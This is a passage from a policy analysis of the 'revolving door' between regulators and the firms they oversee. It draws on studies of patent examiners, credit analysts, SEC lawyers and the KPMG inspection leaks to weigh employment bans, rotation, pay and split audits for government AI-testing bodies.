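The hard part is telling favouritism from admiration. Tabakovic and Wollmann write the protection y that an examiner grants a firm as

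y = θx + η + ε

where x is the examiner's desire to work at the firm, and η and ε make up what the examiner thinks the firm deserves. If θ is above zero, wanting a job there leads to special treatment. The trouble is that η can rise with x. An examiner who admires a firm's applications may approve more of them and also want to work there. A simple comparison would then show leniency even if θ were zero.

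How the office assigns work removes part of this problem. It sends each application to a small specialised unit (one handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives), which assigns it to an examiner more or less at random, so examiners can't collect the easy applications from a favourite firm. The researchers also compared how each examiner treated the later employer with how the same examiner treated other firms, and allowed for how well each firm did with examiners in general. This addresses two innocent explanations, that the examiner was generous to everybody or that the firm's applications were better than average.

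With these adjustments, examiners granted 8.5 percentage points more of the applications from firms that later hired them, and with fewer adjustments, 11.9 points more. Since about two-thirds of applications normally succeed, this means 12.6% to 17.6% more patents for their later employers.

Examiners could still have favoured a firm because they liked it, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for signs that career hopes were responsible. They looked at other firms in the same postcodes as the ones that hired the examiners, reasoning that somebody who took a job in one part of Chicago had probably considered other employers there. The examiners' grant rate for these neighbouring firms was also about 5 percentage points higher.

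The favouritism also varied with the job market, averaging 7.4 points in years of weak private employment growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. In an earlier column, *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann made the stronger claim that it disappeared during the dot-com bust and the Great Recession. If examiners favoured law firms only because they admired them, there would be no obvious reason for the favouritism to vary with the economy.

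Their last check used the colleges that examiners had attended, because people tend to take jobs near their old college. Examiners who later left the office had granted more patents to firms near their old college, but examiners who stayed had not. Affection for a place can also bias a judgement without any job in view. Chicago Booth describes a study of municipal bonds in which credit analysts who had moved away from their home state rated its bonds more generously, which Kimberly Cornaggia, one of the researchers, attributes to happy memories. If such affection explained the patent grants, the examiners who stayed should have favoured firms near their old college too. The check isn't decisive, because people who plan to move back to a place may be fonder of it than people who don't.

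Later patents cited the ones that examiners granted to their future employers 21% to 27% less often. Citations are a common but rough measure of a patent's quality, so this suggests that the extra grants went to weaker inventions and did not just correct the office's excessive strictness, which would have been harmless.

Patents that examiners granted to firms that later hired them were also broader. Examination normally adds about 65 words of qualification to a patent's shortest independent claim, the part that defines what others may not copy. It added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the firm later hired the examiner. Errors in the text of the claims make this result less reliable than the others.

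The same examiners otherwise seem to have been good at their jobs. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. Anyone who looked only at averages would have concluded that the revolving door brought the office better examiners, and would have missed their favours to particular firms.

The study's main weakness is that job prospects were not randomly assigned, so motives can only be inferred. Tabakovic and Wollmann doubt that examiners and firms made explicit deals. They think people's reluctance to annoy someone from whom they will soon want a favour is enough to explain the results.

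### Credit analysts

Credit analysts judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They work for private rating agencies, which are usually paid by the companies they rate, so an agency may have its own reasons to be lenient. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made agencies disclose when an analyst moves to a firm they helped rate. The Sunlight Foundation's *Moody’s has most employees leaving through revolving door* (2011) counted 82 such moves from Moody's in five years, nearly four times as many as from Standard & Poor's.

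Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit rating analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. The study compared these analysts' ratings before the move with those of other agencies. The analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms they rated. General leniency, or an agency's wish to please everyone who pays it, would have inflated the other firms' ratings too.

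Credit analysts inflated their future employers' ratings by 0.18 to 0.23 notches on average, according to Chicago Booth. A notch is one step on the rating scale, so this is equivalent to raising about one future employer in five by a single step. Market measures of the firms' credit quality indicate that the inflated ratings had become less informative, which is evidence against the possibility that analysts rightly rated these firms higher because they knew them better than other agencies did.

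The effect is modest, and it was measured at private rating agencies, which can lose business if investors stop trusting their ratings. A government agency doesn't face that risk, so the effect might be larger among its staff. But it also doesn't need fees from the companies it examines in the way a rating agency does.

Hope of a job can also make an analyst harsher towards the prospective employer's competitors. Ben Lourie, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, studied analysts who recommend shares and who later joined a company they covered. In the year before they moved, they gave that company more favourable forecasts and recommendations, and they downgraded its competitors.

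### When employers want accuracy

Evidence for the opposite view comes from the same industry. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at Moody's and their 24,406 ratings of securities built from loans, issued between 2000 and 2009. The investment banks that put these securities together also hired analysts, and 27% of the 245 went to a prestigious one.

Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later had to correct each rating. A separate team made the corrections, so the analysts could not hide their mistakes. She compared analysts rating the same type of product at the same time. Those who were one standard deviation more accurate were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be hired by one of these banks. The result held when she judged the ratings by investors' eventual losses.

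That could simply mean that banks pick the best people. Kempf tested whether the prospect of a job also made analysts work better, using two events that analysts didn't control but that changed their chances of being hired. These were a sudden change in banks' demand for staff and the departure of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different products. An increase of one standard deviation in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

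Kempf also found favours to prospective employers. Optimism about one bank's deals made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, though general optimism did not help analysts get hired. She found few cases of analysts rating a bank that would soon employ them, and she thinks the benefits of the revolving door may outweigh the costs.

Her study compares Moody's analysts with one another, so it can't show that the accurate ones were accurate enough. Ratings of these securities were notoriously too high before the 2008 financial crisis, and an analyst could be more accurate than most colleagues and still be far too generous. Likewise, an agency that tested AI models could give its staff excellent incentives and still have them all apply too low a standard.

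### Lawyers who became tougher

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces American securities law, and many of its lawyers leave for firms that defend companies against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. When data collection ended, about 31% had left for private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC.

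The study measured the toughness of SEC lawyers by the damages the agency collected, whether they referred the case for criminal prosecution and whether they charged the chief executive personally. Winning was not a useful measure because 93% of cases settled. In cases with damages, lawyers who later left for private firms had obtained larger sums than their colleagues, but the two groups did not differ on the other two measures.

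The pattern was clearer among lawyers who went to firms that often defended clients against the SEC. These firms had the most to gain from lenient enforcement, but the lawyers they hired had tended to be tougher. Moving from the middle of the range to the top quarter in how much a firm specialised in this work was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

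However, some outcomes were weaker when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts would be most useful in these places. deHaan and his colleagues tested many such subgroups and found weaker results for only some outcomes, so a few of these exceptions may be due to chance.

The study's largest gap is that it covers only cases the SEC has filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so more safely by never bringing charges, and the SEC doesn't release the names of those it investigated but didn't charge. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in cases that had attracted a lot of press coverage. They reasoned that lawyers can't easily drop such cases, so any leniency should appear in the penalties, but they found none there. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government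 Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

Ed deHaan has also said that the lawyers may have picked the easiest cases to win. Patent examiners could not select their cases, because the office assigned their applications.

### Bank regulators and other officials

Lucca and colleagues used online CVs to test whether bank regulators leave for industry more often when enforcement is lax, as the leniency theory predicts. They compared job moves with enforcement in different American states. People both joined and left regulatory agencies more often when enforcement was intense, though departures rose much less than arrivals. They conclude that this fits firms hiring regulators for their knowledge of regulation better than it fits regulators trading leniency for jobs.

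This study is the weakest of the group as evidence about examiners' findings, because it has no data on individual decisions. A small number of examiners could have gone easy on their next employers without affecting a state's totals. *The Revolving Door in Banking Regulation*, an earlier draft by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2013), left open whether the revolving door distorts regulation in "a few critical regulatory positions". The sample also includes only people who put their careers online, which younger people do more often.

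Several studies of other public officials have found leniency. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, cite research by Tenekedjieva on American state insurance commissioners, 38% of whom moved to the insurance industry between 2000 and 2018. She found signs of lenient financial oversight by those commissioners before they moved. Another study they cite found that agency staff who later went to the private sector had issued fewer and less costly regulations than those who stayed. For drug reviewers, there is only a count of later jobs. Of 55 medical reviewers who assessed cancer drugs at the FDA between 2001 and 2010, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies.

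Emery and Faccio examined the careers of more than 420,000 people in top corporate jobs and found that a company was 75% more likely than usual to win a contract from an agency in the year before it hired a senior person from there. The timing alone doesn't show whether the job was a reward or the company hired the person to help carry out the contract. The increase was no larger when companies hired the most powerful officials, who had the most to offer, so Emery and Faccio don't regard it as clear evidence of favours. Similarly, a developer that hires a tester soon after a favourable report may want someone who understands the safeguards covered in the report.

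Officials occasionally admit to trading favours for a later job. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, pleaded guilty to a corruption felony after inflating the price in a contract to lease aircraft from Boeing, her future employer. She was sentenced to nine months in jail.

### How all of this can be true

The studies measured whether people who later leave do better or worse work than their colleagues, and whether they treat the firm that hires them differently from other firms. The table shows the results for each question separately.

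| Who | Work in general | Treatment of the later employer |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Patents with 6–9% more citations | 8.5–11.9 points more patents, with 21–27% fewer citations |
| Analysts of corporate debt (Cornaggia and colleagues) | No inflation at other firms they rated | Ratings 0.18–0.23 notches too high |
| Analysts of loan-based securities (Kempf) | More accurate than colleagues | More optimistic about the hiring bank's deals |
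| SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Larger damages, especially before joining specialist firms | Not the auditee, but a firm that defends it |

None of the studies in the table found that the revolving door made officials' work worse in general, but those that could look directly at how officials treated their later employers all found favours. An official can be excellent at the job and still make an exception for one firm, and an employer can value both the skill and the favour.

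The employer's interests explain some of the difference between lawyers and examiners. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC doesn't pay the damages. Tough prosecutors may even bring it business, because companies that fear them need good lawyers. A patent firm, by contrast, benefits directly when an examiner approves its application, since approval justifies its fee. A bank that sells loan-based securities gains from a generous rating of its own deals, but may not care how the analyst rates other banks' deals.

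The task also matters, because people have more reason to be strict or accurate if a future employer can see that they are and recognise it as skill. A prosecutor who wins against an opponent shows skill to everyone in court. An examiner who rejects a weak application does little to impress anyone. Credit ratings fall somewhere in between, because an inaccurate rating becomes visible only when the borrower gets into trouble.

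Discretion makes favours possible. Patent examiners decide alone, with light supervision, and each decision is too small to attract attention. A lawyer on a large SEC case has fewer chances to make an exception unnoticed, because colleagues, a judge and sometimes the press are watching.

### The leaks to KPMG

An inspector can help a future employer by leaking inspection plans as well as by making lenient findings. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. It keeps secret which audits it will examine until it notifies the firm, so that the firm can't tidy up the files beforehand. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB staff told KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, which of its audits would be inspected.

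Much of the detail comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018), which contains allegations against individuals, not findings. The PCAOB had faulted 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in its 2013 programme. KPMG then recruited Brian Sweet from the team that inspected it, so the firm was evidently not rewarding lenient inspections. On his last day at the PCAOB, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2015 and the criteria for choosing them. On his first day at KPMG, his new colleagues began asking about inspections over lunch. According to the SEC, Sweet felt insecure in his position and wanted to look like a team player, so the pressure on him continued after he got the job.

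Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's who still led inspections at the PCAOB, wanted to follow him to KPMG. On 11 May 2015 Sweet told her he would give her CV to his boss. The next day he asked her for a confidential document about KPMG's audits, and she sent it from her personal e-mail account. About two weeks later she told the PCAOB's ethics staff that she was withdrawing from all work on KPMG because she was seeking a job there. In June she told Sweet that the PCAOB had cancelled one of its planned inspections of KPMG. KPMG made her an offer in July. Her withdrawal stopped her from judging the firm, but she could still hear about its inspections and pass the news on.

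The most damaging leak came from a third inspector, Jeffrey Wada. In March 2016 he learned that the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion, and told a colleague that it had "screwed" him. He no longer worked on KPMG inspections, but he opened the list of the firm's audits due for inspection and read twelve names to Holder by phone. When he leaked again in 2017, he was seeking a job at KPMG himself, the SEC alleged. Anger and friendship may have motivated him as much as ambition.

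When the 2016 list arrived, KPMG had already issued its reports on these audits, but its rules allowed staff 45 days to assemble the final files. Senior partners used that time to have the audit files for at least seven banks reviewed again. The 2017 leak came to light before it could affect any inspection.

According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), senior KPMG staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits to be inspected, and oversaw a programme to revise audit papers after the reports had gone out so that inspectors would find fewer faults. KPMG paid the $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams. The firm admitted the facts in the SEC's order, which makes this better evidence than most of the studies offer.

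In the criminal cases, six people, including Sweet, Holder and Wada, had pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges or been convicted at trial. The charges depended on the PCAOB's inspection plans being "property". In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case that advance information about an agency's planned regulation was not government property. Prosecutors then conceded that they also had too little evidence to show that the PCAOB's plans were property, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). In December 2023 the court sent the cases of Wada and a KPMG partner, David Middendorf, back for dismissal.

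According to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024), Holder's conviction was the last to be thrown out, in March 2024. None of this means that the leaks didn't happen. All six lost the right to practise before the SEC, and most lost or gave up their accounting licences. The SEC dropped a further case against Wada and Middendorf because of a problem with access to its computer files, which ended 42 cases in all. The PCAOB tightened its data security and set up an internal line for ethics tips.

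### What carries over to AI tests

In AI testing, as in patent examination, the likely employer benefits directly from a mild decision. A developer suffers directly from a harsh report, unlike a law firm defending somebody else. The patent and credit-rating results are therefore the better guide to how testers might treat a developer they expect to join.

In other ways, AI auditing is closer to the work of the SEC lawyers. Developers can recognise a skilful test, which should encourage effort, and teams do much of the work, which should make it harder for one person to change a result. The most plausible prediction is that testing will be good overall, with some favours to particular developers in the parts that depend on one person's judgement. An agency could not rule out such favours by showing that its reports are generally good.

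The PCAOB case applies most directly to AI auditing. The questions in a private benchmark could be as useful to a developer as the list of inspections was to KPMG, and both current and former staff can leak them. A comparison of strict and lenient testers would not detect such a leak. The failed prosecutions also suggest that American fraud law may not protect a public body's test plans, though other laws might, particularly if the plans are classified.

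The numbers in these studies, such as the 8.5 percentage points more patents that examiners granted to a future employer, can't be used to predict how much AI testers would favour a future employer's models. Patent examiners are mostly recent graduates who make many small decisions, while reports on advanced AI models are rare and ministers may read them.

The effect is also hard to measure because there are so few verdicts. Suppose testers normally pass 67% of models but pass 75.5% of those from developers they later join, the same gap as in the patent study. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 880 verdicts, half from testers who later joined the developer and half from testers who didn't. If six developers each submitted four models a year, collecting that many would take more than 36 years, even if the verdicts were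 split evenly between the two groups.

Researchers could learn more from the smaller decisions inside each audit. Testers judge whether each of a model's answers was harmful, or how much help it gave, and other people could regrade the same answers without knowing who made the model. Regrading would produce thousands of comparisons, but many would come from the same few testers, so researchers would learn more about those individuals than about testers in general. Regrading would also miss decisions not to run a test, just as the SEC study missed cases that nobody brought.

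A study comparable to the patent one would need these records:

- who chose the tests, graded the answers and wrote the conclusions in each audit, and how the agency assigned them;
- the individual results and successive drafts, including tests that staff proposed and dropped;
- where each tester went afterwards, when talks about the job began, and the same information for testers who stayed;
- who had access to private questions and inspection plans, and when;
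- a second measurement of the same model, or later evidence of harm, to show whether a mild finding was also a wrong one.

The US testing centre's published evaluations could not replace these records, because they concentrate on models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, where few American testers can be hoping to work. It would be more useful to compare the centre's mostly unpublished findings on different American developers. An outside researcher or the GAO could do this under a duty of confidentiality, without publishing the dangerous details or the testers' names.

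## Rules on later employment, rotation and pay

Agencies don't need to wait for such records before limiting which jobs their staff may take after leaving, and most governments already have rules on this. Governments wrote these rules for officials in general, so they are strictest about lobbying, which few AI testers would be hired to do.

### Disclosing job talks and stepping aside

The mildest rules apply while an official is still in office. If testers have to report job talks with a developer, the agency can review their recent work on that developer's models and is more likely to discover any leniency. A recusal rule goes further and prevents such leniency by requiring testers to step aside from evaluating a possible employer's model.

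In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 208 bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances or those of an employer with whom they are negotiating for a job. Federal ethics regulations require recusal earlier, for instance once the official has sent a CV. Officials who disclose their finances publicly must notify their ethics office within three working days of starting negotiations. Most testers are too junior for the notification rule, but they must still recuse themselves. EU staff must report any personal interest that could impair their independence.

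These rules are easy to avoid, because a tester can wait until after leaving to discuss a job. If a developer's engineer says "call me when you leave" and the tester doesn't follow up, there may be no talks to report, but the tester can still hope for a job. A recused tester can also still learn about the work, as Cynthia Holder did when she stepped aside from inspecting KPMG but still heard about its inspections. An agency would need to cut off a recused tester's access to test plans as well as reassign the work.

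Recusal probably puts off few recruits, but the agency loses the tester's help on some audits. That loss is small if a tester in job talks with one of six developers can still work on the other five, but larger if the tester is the agency's only virologist.

### Bans on contacting the old agency

Another law, 18 U.S.C. 207, limits whom American officials may contact on a new employer's behalf after they leave government. The Code of Federal Regulations states that the law doesn't stop them from taking a job, whoever the employer is.

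The Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) explains the rules for most staff of the US testing centre. After leaving, they may never try to influence the government on someone else's behalf over a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which they took a substantial part. If they were responsible for a matter in their last year but did not take a substantial part in it, the ban lasts two years. Both bans allow them to help behind the scenes.

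An audit of a particular developer's model would probably count as a specific matter, but the audit of its next model might well count as a new one, so the "lifetime" ban could lose most of its effect within months. A former tester can also prepare a developer's models for government tests without breaking either ban, as long as a colleague handles communication with the government. Former staff are not allowed to use non-public information, such as private test questions, but a breach would be hard to prove.

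Senior officials also face a one-year ban on contacting their old agency about any official action, even on matters they never worked on. In 2026 "senior" means base pay of at least $197,220. The ordinary federal pay scale stops below that, so the ban wouldn't cover most testers. Nor does it cover the whole department. According to the Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026), NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, count as separate agencies. A former head of the testing centre could therefore join a developer and immediately lobby the export control bureau, unless the Senate had confirmed them or they had worked on the matter in question.

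Contact bans lower the value of an official's connections. They have little effect on a tester who hopes for a research job, because an engineer rarely needs to lobby. For the same reason, they are unlikely to discourage many engineers from joining the agency.

### Bans and delays on the job itself

British and European rules can block or delay a public official's later job. In the United Kingdom, an advisory committee, ACOBA, used to vet the later jobs of ministers and the most senior officials. The government closed it on 13 October 2025 and gave its work on officials to the Civil Service Commission, according to the official notice *ACOBA's closure*. Departments still decide most other cases.

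The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover all civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts. For staff below the senior civil service, the rules normally apply for one year after they leave, and they need approval only if they meet one of several conditions, such as having had any official dealings with the new employer in the last two years. Testers who have worked on a developer's models should therefore have to apply for approval before joining it. The department can impose a waiting period, keep the person off certain work or advise that the job is unsuitable.

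The department that runs the UK AI Security Institute and promotes the AI industry therefore decides on later jobs for most of the institute's staff. The Cabinet Office's guidance also treats a return to a former profession as a reason for leniency. This makes sense for a doctor returning to a hospital, but it would also help a tester who came from an AI developer and wants to return to one.

The largest weakness is enforcement. The Ethics and Integrity Commission, a public standards watchdog, reported in July 2026 that critics call the rules "toothless" because breaking them brings bad publicity but no meaningful penalty. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reports that the watchdog recommended exploring penalties, including some for the new employer. Most testers are unlikely to face even bad publicity, since departments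 publish their decisions only on senior civil servants. *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (Markson, 2026) reports that the Civil Service Commission was also reviewing the rules and was due to finish by autumn. In November the Institute for Government, a think tank, was still calling reform "long overdue".

EU officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, the institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to the person's last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests. If the institution does not respond within 30 working days, it is taken to have consented. The rule also covers contract agents, who include many of the EU AI Office's technical specialists. The written rules are the strongest of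 the three systems, but the European Ombudsman examined 100 of the Commission's decisions and urged it in 2022 to forbid more jobs temporarily when conditions would be hard to monitor.

A rule for American bank examiners more directly addresses testers' hopes of later jobs. Congress passed it in 2004, after the lead examiner of Riggs Bank had gone to work for the bank. Examiners who had continuing, broad responsibility for a bank during at least two of their last twelve months in the job may not take pay from that bank for a year after leaving, but they may join any other bank immediately.

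| Rule | Whom it covers | How long it lasts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recusal (section 208) | Officials seeking a job | While the talks or the job offer last | Agency ethics office; Justice Department |
| US contact bans (section 207) | All former officials, on matters they handled | For the life of the matter, or two years if they only supervised it | Justice Department; up to five years in prison |
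| US senior contact ban (section 207) | Base pay of $197,220 or more | One year | Justice Department; up to five years in prison |
| US bank examiner ban | Senior examiners, for the bank they examined | One year | Bank regulators; fines or a ban from banking |
| UK appointment rules | All civil servants | One year; two for senior staff | Department or Civil Service Commission; no legal penalty |
| EU Article 16 | Officials and contract agents | Two years | The institution; disciplinary action, including pension cuts |

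### Officials who stayed below the pay threshold

The best evidence on how such rules affect people still in office comes from the American contact ban for senior officials. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used 22 million federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021 to see whether officials kept their pay below the level that triggers the ban.

In 33 agencies, an unusually large number of salaries fell just below the threshold. The researchers estimate that 49% of the staff at these agencies responded to the prospect of a private job, giving up about $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary. These employees had earlier earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, but their progress slowed as they approached the threshold. They were also more likely to leave the government.

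People could have other reasons to keep their salaries below the threshold, so the SEC's history is a useful check. SEC staff were exempt from the ban until 2013, and their salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold then brought more enforcement actions than before, relative to colleagues below it. This suggests that hoping for private jobs had made them more lenient, although the number of actions doesn't indicate whether the extra cases were good. The lawyers who stayed above the threshold may also have been those least interested in leaving.

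Kalmenovitz and colleagues put these estimates into a model of the whole federal government. Doubling the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These effects are small, partly because officials can avoid the ban by earning slightly less. The researchers suggest that better internal supervision might achieve more. A ban on taking the job would be harder to avoid and could have much larger effects on leniency and recruitment.

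A 2007 law barred congressional staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that staff then moved into the pay range just below the limit. A rule for AI testers would be harder to avoid if it depended on what they had worked on, which they can't change by turning down a raise.

### A one-year ban for an AI evaluator

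An AI evaluator's skills date quickly. In the earlier example, a lenient report raised a tester's chance of a job by a = 5 percentage points, the job was worth W = $1 million more than the alternative, and the expected penalty qL was $20,000. Suppose now that the evaluator must wait T years, and that each year away from the newest models leaves only a share s of the job's extra value. Leniency then pays if

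aWsᵀ > qL.

If s is 60%, the job is worth $600,000 more after a year's wait, and leniency still pays. It stops paying only if the wait exceeds about 1.8 years.

A ban also makes the agency less attractive to honest applicants, who may be counting on a well-paid job later. If an evaluator has a 50% chance of getting the job without doing anyone a favour, a one-year ban costs them, on average, half of $400,000, or $200,000.

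| Length of ban | Extra value of the job | Net gain from leniency | Expected cost to an honest recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Six months | $775,000 | $18,700 | $113,000 |
| One year | $600,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Two years | $360,000 | –$2,000 | $320,000 |

With these figures, a one-year ban reduces the temptation to be lenient by $20,000 and the value of the public job to a recruit by $200,000. The second reduction is larger because the ban lowers the value of the whole later job, while leniency accounts for only a small part of the chance of getting that job. Where qL is near zero, as in close calls, even a two-year ban leaves some temptation.

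The developer can also get around the ban by waiting until it ends and then paying the evaluator an extra $400,000 on arrival, which is cheap if a mild finding was worth $50 million. A developer that only wants the evaluator's skills has less reason to pay this, because the skills are a year old by then. The ban could therefore discourage employers who hire for skill more than those who hire to reward a favour, which is roughly the opposite of its purpose.

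A waiting period before evaluators can join a developer works better against leaks than against the hope of a later job. If the agency replaces its private test questions every few months, an evaluator who joins a developer a year later will remember little that is still useful, even if the developer can wait to hire them.

### Would anyone competent still apply?

Opponents of strict bans on later employment argue that the bans would leave public bodies without competent testers. The people best able to test an advanced model are largely the people developers want to hire, and they already accept much lower pay to work in government. If taking a government job also meant a year of unemployment afterwards, many would presumably go straight to a developer.

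Governments have accepted the argument that strict rules on later jobs deter recruits. In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission abolished a clearance rule for former staff that was stricter than the law for other agencies. The agency's *Rules of Practice* (2026) gives as one reason that the rule had "chilled" the hiring of economists and technologists, who faced no such rule elsewhere in government. It cites no hiring figures. Pat McFadden, the minister behind the British reform, also complained that the old system "puts people off government roles", according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*.

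A ban might also lead those who do apply to work less hard. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a cooling-off period could remove a reason for people to work hard and show their skill, citing Kempf's study of credit analysts. Evidence on the SEC lawyers covered by the contact ban suggests the opposite.

There is also some evidence that people who move between government and business make active regulators. Duchin and Wang found that agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads who had moved between the two. This is a correlation, and agencies that enforce a lot may attract such people, but it suggests that a rule keeping them out could make an agency less active.

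It is reasonable to fear that a ban on later employment would hurt recruitment, but nobody has measured how many AI specialists would refuse a testing job because of a one-year ban. The estimate of a 0.13% fall in labour supply comes from a model of a mild ban across the whole government, and AI developers are not seeking to hire most federal employees.

Paying people while they wait would reduce the problem. The British rules already allow this, though departments must first look for other work the person could do and consult the Cabinet Office about any payment. At $180,000 each, ten departures a year would cost $1.8 million, or 18% of the US testing centre's budget. Paid leave is a good way to protect secrets but a poor way to make testers stricter, because if they spend it on research that keeps their skills fresh, the later job keeps most of its value and appeal.

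A narrower restriction, modelled on the one for bank examiners, would cover only the developers whose audits a tester had led. In the earlier example, where each of six developers is 30% likely to make an offer, excluding one would cost the tester about $50,000, a quarter of the cost of the general one-year ban. The tester would also have less reason to worry about annoying the audited developer, since it couldn't hire them soon anyway. *Standards Matter 2*, a report by Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life, proposed a broader rule, under which officials with significant and direct responsibility for policy, regulation or contracts relevant to a company could not join it for two years.

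Alternatively, the agency could let testers take any job they like but recheck their last year of work on the new employer's models. American credit rating agencies already have to do these "look-back" reviews when an analyst joins a company they rated. In the example, leniency is no longer worthwhile for the tester once the chance of getting caught rises from 1% to just over 2.5%. This achieves about as much as a two-year ban and places almost no burden on an honest tester. The agency would have to keep the tested version of the model, or at least complete records of its answers.

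### Rotation between developers

Rotation limits how long a tester works with the same developer. This weakens friendships and reduces repeated favours, and a new tester may notice what the last one had stopped questioning.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long rotated its resident inspectors, who work full-time at a nuclear plant, normally at least two to a site. They may generally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The limit gives inspectors time to learn a complicated plant while reducing the risk that they come to identify with the people who run it. Government evaluators stationed inside AI companies would face the same trade-off, but seven years would be far too long for them, since it is more than twice as long as the AI testing bodies have existed.

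The evidence for rotation comes mostly from private auditors. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied almost 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Some factories may have improved after the first visit, although the researchers tried to allow for that. A three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not stop audit firms in Gujarat from filing false reports.

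Rotation does little about the hope of a job. A tester who moves from one developer to another has a new possible employer to please, and the first can still hire them later. Rotation also conflicts with the narrow ban. A tester who has led audits of two of the six developers would have a 76% chance of an offer from at least one of the other four, and one who had led audits of all six in the past year could join none of them. A small agency may have to choose between rotation and the ban, or rotate its lead testers only every couple of years. In the meantime, it could bring in a second tester who is new to the developer to review each audit. Rotation should do little harm to recruitment, since testers wouldn't have to move house as nuclear inspectors do, but the agency would lose some knowledge of a developer's systems with each change.

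### Higher public pay

Higher pay makes a job with the developer less attractive and gives the tester more to lose. It is also the only one of these safeguards that should help recruitment. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes an experiment in which the Mexican government advertised public jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some randomly chosen places and the same jobs at 3,750 in others. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and were no less motivated to serve the public.

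It is unclear whether higher pay makes officials more honest. Ghana doubled its police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribery on the roads. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang (2015), in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, compared bribes paid by lorry drivers in Ghana and neighbouring countries, and found that the Ghanaian police collected more money in bribes after the raise. Road policing is very different from AI testing, but the result is a reason not to raise pay without also raising the chance of getting caught.

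For AI testers, the pay gap is too wide to close. Paying 50 testers an extra $100,000 a year each would take half of the US centre's budget. For a tester who expected to stay two more years, the later job would still be worth $800,000 more than the public one, and the temptation in the example would fall only from $50,000 to $40,000. A large enough rise in base pay would also bring testers under the one-year contact ban, and some might refuse the rise for that reason, as officials in other agencies seem to have done. Smaller rises could still be worthwhile if more experienced testers stayed as a result, because the agency would have fewer testers to replace and fewer would take its test questions to a developer.

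## Dividing the audit among several bodies

A government can also accept that some testers will be biased, and arrange audits so that one biased body does less damage. It can split an audit among several bodies, or have two bodies each do the whole audit. These two arrangements have nearly opposite effects on the chance that a bad finding stays hidden.

### Splitting an audit and repeating it

Suppose one body runs the tests, another judges the results, and each independently hides a bad finding 30% of the time. The finding becomes public only if both pass it on, which happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). A single auditor that hid bad findings equally often would release 70% of them, which would be better for the public.

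Splitting an audit therefore helps only if it makes each body more honest. In this example, each would have to hide fewer than about 16% of bad findings. That may be possible, because judges can't favour a developer if they don't know whose model gave the answers, and testers can't aim for a pass mark they haven't been told. But with few developers, an experienced judge may recognise a model from its style. A complete record from the testers also helps, because a second judge can then read the same evidence.

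Having several bodies each do the whole audit is more powerful than dividing it among them. If two auditors each hide 30% of bad findings, independently of each other, both will hide the same finding only 9% of the time.

Now suppose something, such as a minister who controls both auditors, silences them both in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, each independently hides a bad finding 12.5% of the time. Each auditor still hides 30% of bad findings overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so anyone who studied only one of them would notice no difference. But both now hide the same finding 21.25% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²).

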